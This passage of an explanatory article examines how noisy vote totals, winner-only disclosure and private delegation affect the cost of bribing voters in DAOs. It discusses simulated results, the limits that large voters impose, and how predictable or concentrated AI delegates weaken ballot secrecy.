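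Noise can also make the wrong side appear to win. If no leads by 50.1% to 49.9%, an error of 0.2 points towards yes reverses the order. The researchers' version therefore publishes the true winner with the noisy totals. The losing side could still occasionally have the larger published total, and members would then have to trust the announced winner, or a proof of it, over the totals.

Breckenridge and colleagues suggest how a DAO could check the noise. Systems like MACI already use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a count is correct. The noise could come from a hash of data the operator has committed to, so the operator couldn't pick a convenient value, and the proof could cover that step too.

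### Why large voters stay exposed

Noise like this normally provides differential privacy, a standard guarantee that limits how much one person's data can affect what is published. A system that always names the true winner can't offer that guarantee, because the result alone can reveal someone's vote. In the example, the holder of 3.5 tokens has more than half of the 6.5 total, so anyone who learns that "yes" won knows she voted yes, however much noise is added.

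The researchers had to prove a separate limit on the bribe margin. At the 10% setting, it works out as

*α* ≤ *Δ* + (1 − *Δ*) × (1 − 20^(−5*s*))

where *s* is the voter's share of the votes cast. If her vote is pivotal, the winner's name gives her away. If it isn't, Victor has to judge from the noisy totals whether her tokens moved to yes, which is easier the more tokens she has. This table applies the second part of the formula to voters of different sizes and leaves out their chance of being pivotal:

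| Share of votes cast | Highest bribe margin | Her price compared with public voting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 67 times |
| 1% | 13.9% | 7.2 times |
| 5% | 52.7% | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 77.6% | 1.3 times |
| 20% | 95.0% | 1.05 times |

Large voters are also more likely to be pivotal, which reduces the benefit further. Noise therefore protects the voters Victor has least reason to bribe. In the researchers' simulation of a 452-voter ApeCoin vote, the cheapest plan paid only 29 voters when every vote was public, and fewer when the DAO published less.

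### How much noise would help real DAOs

To estimate the effect in practice, the researchers simulated bribery on 3,582 two-option proposals from 30 DAOs. There is no record of how strongly members cared about past proposals, so the researchers inferred preferences from the votes. In their model, a person who voted no would vote no again about 84% of the time without a bribe. The briber aimed for a 90% chance of reversing the real result.

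They grouped the proposals by the smallest number of voters who could have changed the result by switching sides. Each figure below is the ratio of what the briber had to spend to what it would have spent under fully public voting, averaged with a geometric mean so that a doubling and a halving cancel out.

| Proposals | Number | Noisy totals and winner | Winner only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,582 | 1.5 times | 2.9 times |
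| At least five voters needed to change the result | 649 | 4.1 times | 14.2 times |

Most proposals gained less than the average. If the price of bribery rose by a factor of 4.1 for the 649 proposals and 1.5 overall, it rose by a factor of only about 1.2 for the other 2,933. Even announcing only the winner would have roughly doubled the price for those proposals. At Balancer, an exchange, a single voter had more than half the weight on almost every proposal, so hiding the totals would have achieved nothing.

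Changing a result took an average of 13 or more voters in only four of the DAOs, including Aavegotchi, and fewer than six in all the others. Adding more noise wouldn't fix this for the others, since at Aavegotchi, where the researchers studied the effect of noise most closely, the benefit levelled off beyond about 10%.

The 2026 version of the study, published at the computer security conference USENIX Security, reports that noise raised the cost of bribery by an average factor of 3.5 across 2,503 proposals, compared with 1.5 in the earlier version. It leaves out proposals where one voter had a majority, but that can't explain the whole difference. Even if the dropped proposals had shown no gain, removing them would have lifted the earlier average to only about 1.8. The two versions also search for the cheapest set of bribes in different ways, which probably accounts for much of the rest.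 Both versions find that large voters limit the benefit of noise, and that finding is safer to rely on than either average.

Both versions compare noisy totals with fully public votes. Neither gives a figure for secret ballots with exact totals, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the noise and how much from hiding the ballots.

The model also covers only two options, so its results don't apply directly to an election like Arbitrum's with twelve candidates, although the attacks on exact totals work with any number. It assumes that everyone votes, which rules out Victor paying people to abstain. It assumes that voters are rational and weigh only the outcome and the bribe, whereas the jurors at Kleros turned down bribes that, in theory, they should have taken. It treats voters' preferences as independent of one another, which is doubtful for people and more so for AI delegates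 that run on the same underlying model.

### What members would give up

With 10% noise, a vote that split 55 to 45 might appear as 60 to 40. Members would still know roughly how much support a proposal had, but the figures would be less useful to an owner who wants to check her delegate. If 300 owners had asked their delegates to vote no, a published count of 250 no votes would no longer prove that their operator had cheated, because the difference might be noise. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest using more noise for valuable or disputed proposals and less for routine ones, but members are likely to want exact figures most when a vote is disputed.

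*Kite* (2025), which describes the private delegation system of the same name, points out that members who can't see a running total don't know whether their votes could matter, and may not bother to vote. The paper suggests publishing noisy totals during the vote, though this would give up some privacy.

A DAO that wanted to publish only the winner would also have to keep the totals from whoever counts the votes, since that person could sell them to Victor. *Enforcing Winner-Only Disclosure* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a system that compares the encrypted total with the passing threshold and decrypts only the result of that comparison. Five trustees share the work, and the totals stay secret even if four of them collude. With 1,024 voters, the whole process took 28.5 minutes, which is fast enough for votes that stay open for days. Most of that time went to proofs that each ballot was valid,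 and the encrypted count took 157 seconds.

### AI delegates with predictable votes

Victor needs to know each voter's weight to learn anything about individual votes from the totals. AI delegates wouldn't make those weights harder to find in DAOs where delegation is public. Beccuti and Schneider suggest keeping the votes of Cardano's delegates secret until the deadline, while showing who has voted and with what weight so that the community can encourage turnout. Their design reveals the votes afterwards, so Victor wouldn't need to infer them. If a DAO kept the votes secret permanently but still published the weights, Victor could use those weights to analyze the totals.

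AI delegates could also make votes easier to guess. *DAO-AI* prints its agent's instruction templates, which would help Victor run a copy and predict the agent's votes. *Toward Web 4.0* takes that study's results as a sign that language models can already approximate the median voter.

Each vote that Victor can predict is one fewer to search for. Sixty voters are too many for the subset-sum attack, but if 20 of them are AI delegates whose votes he can predict, only 40 are left. If each prediction has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, he gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. But he could detect a mistake from the exact totals, because almost certainly no group of the remaining voters would match them. He could then reverse one prediction at a time and search again. This would succeed if he had made at most one mistake, which happens about 74% of the time.

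Predictable votes would weaken secret ballots even if every vote had equal weight. If Victor could predict 999 of 1,000 votes, he could work out the last one from the total. If that vote were Maria's, the total would serve as her receipt, even though she had proved nothing to him herself.

Noise gives better protection. The figures in the table of voter sizes already account for Victor possibly knowing how everybody else voted, so a holder with 0.1% of the votes keeps nearly all of that protection unless her vote is pivotal. The case for noise gets stronger as a DAO adds AI delegates, provided that each one holds only a small share of the votes.

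### One delegate with many people's votes

Many AI delegates wouldn't be small voters, so noise in the published totals would protect less against bribery. When 100 owners each hold 0.1% of the votes and vote separately, noise can multiply the price of each vote by up to 67. If they all delegate to one agent, it votes with 10%, and the noise multiplies its price by at most 1.3. LobbyFi had slightly more than 10% of the votes cast at Arbitrum, so its votes would have been about as easy to check as that agent's.

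Running 100 separate agents instead of one wouldn't help if the same operator controlled them all. Victor would make a single deal with the operator and then look for a 10% shift in the totals. The noise has to hide all the votes that one bribe can move, however many wallets hold them. In the earlier example, Victor paid an operator with 600 of 1,000 votes only if yes received at least 600. An error that usually stays below 100 votes would make that test less reliable but still useful.

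Private delegation could make such concentration harder to notice. *Kite* warns that one delegate might gather enough votes to pass proposals alone without anybody realising, and suggests periodically publishing each delegate's approximate voting power. Approximate figures would also prevent the subset-sum attack, which needs exact weights, but Victor could still tell when a delegate is too large to have been on the losing side.

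A DAO can't do much to hide the vote of a delegate that size, so it would lose little by making large delegates vote in public. It could keep secret ballots and noisy totals for members who vote for themselves or overrule their delegate. Those members' votes would be well hidden only if each member had little voting power and decided independently. If thousands of them used personal agents from one company, a bribe to that company could move all their votes at once, and Victor could confirm from the totals that they had moved.
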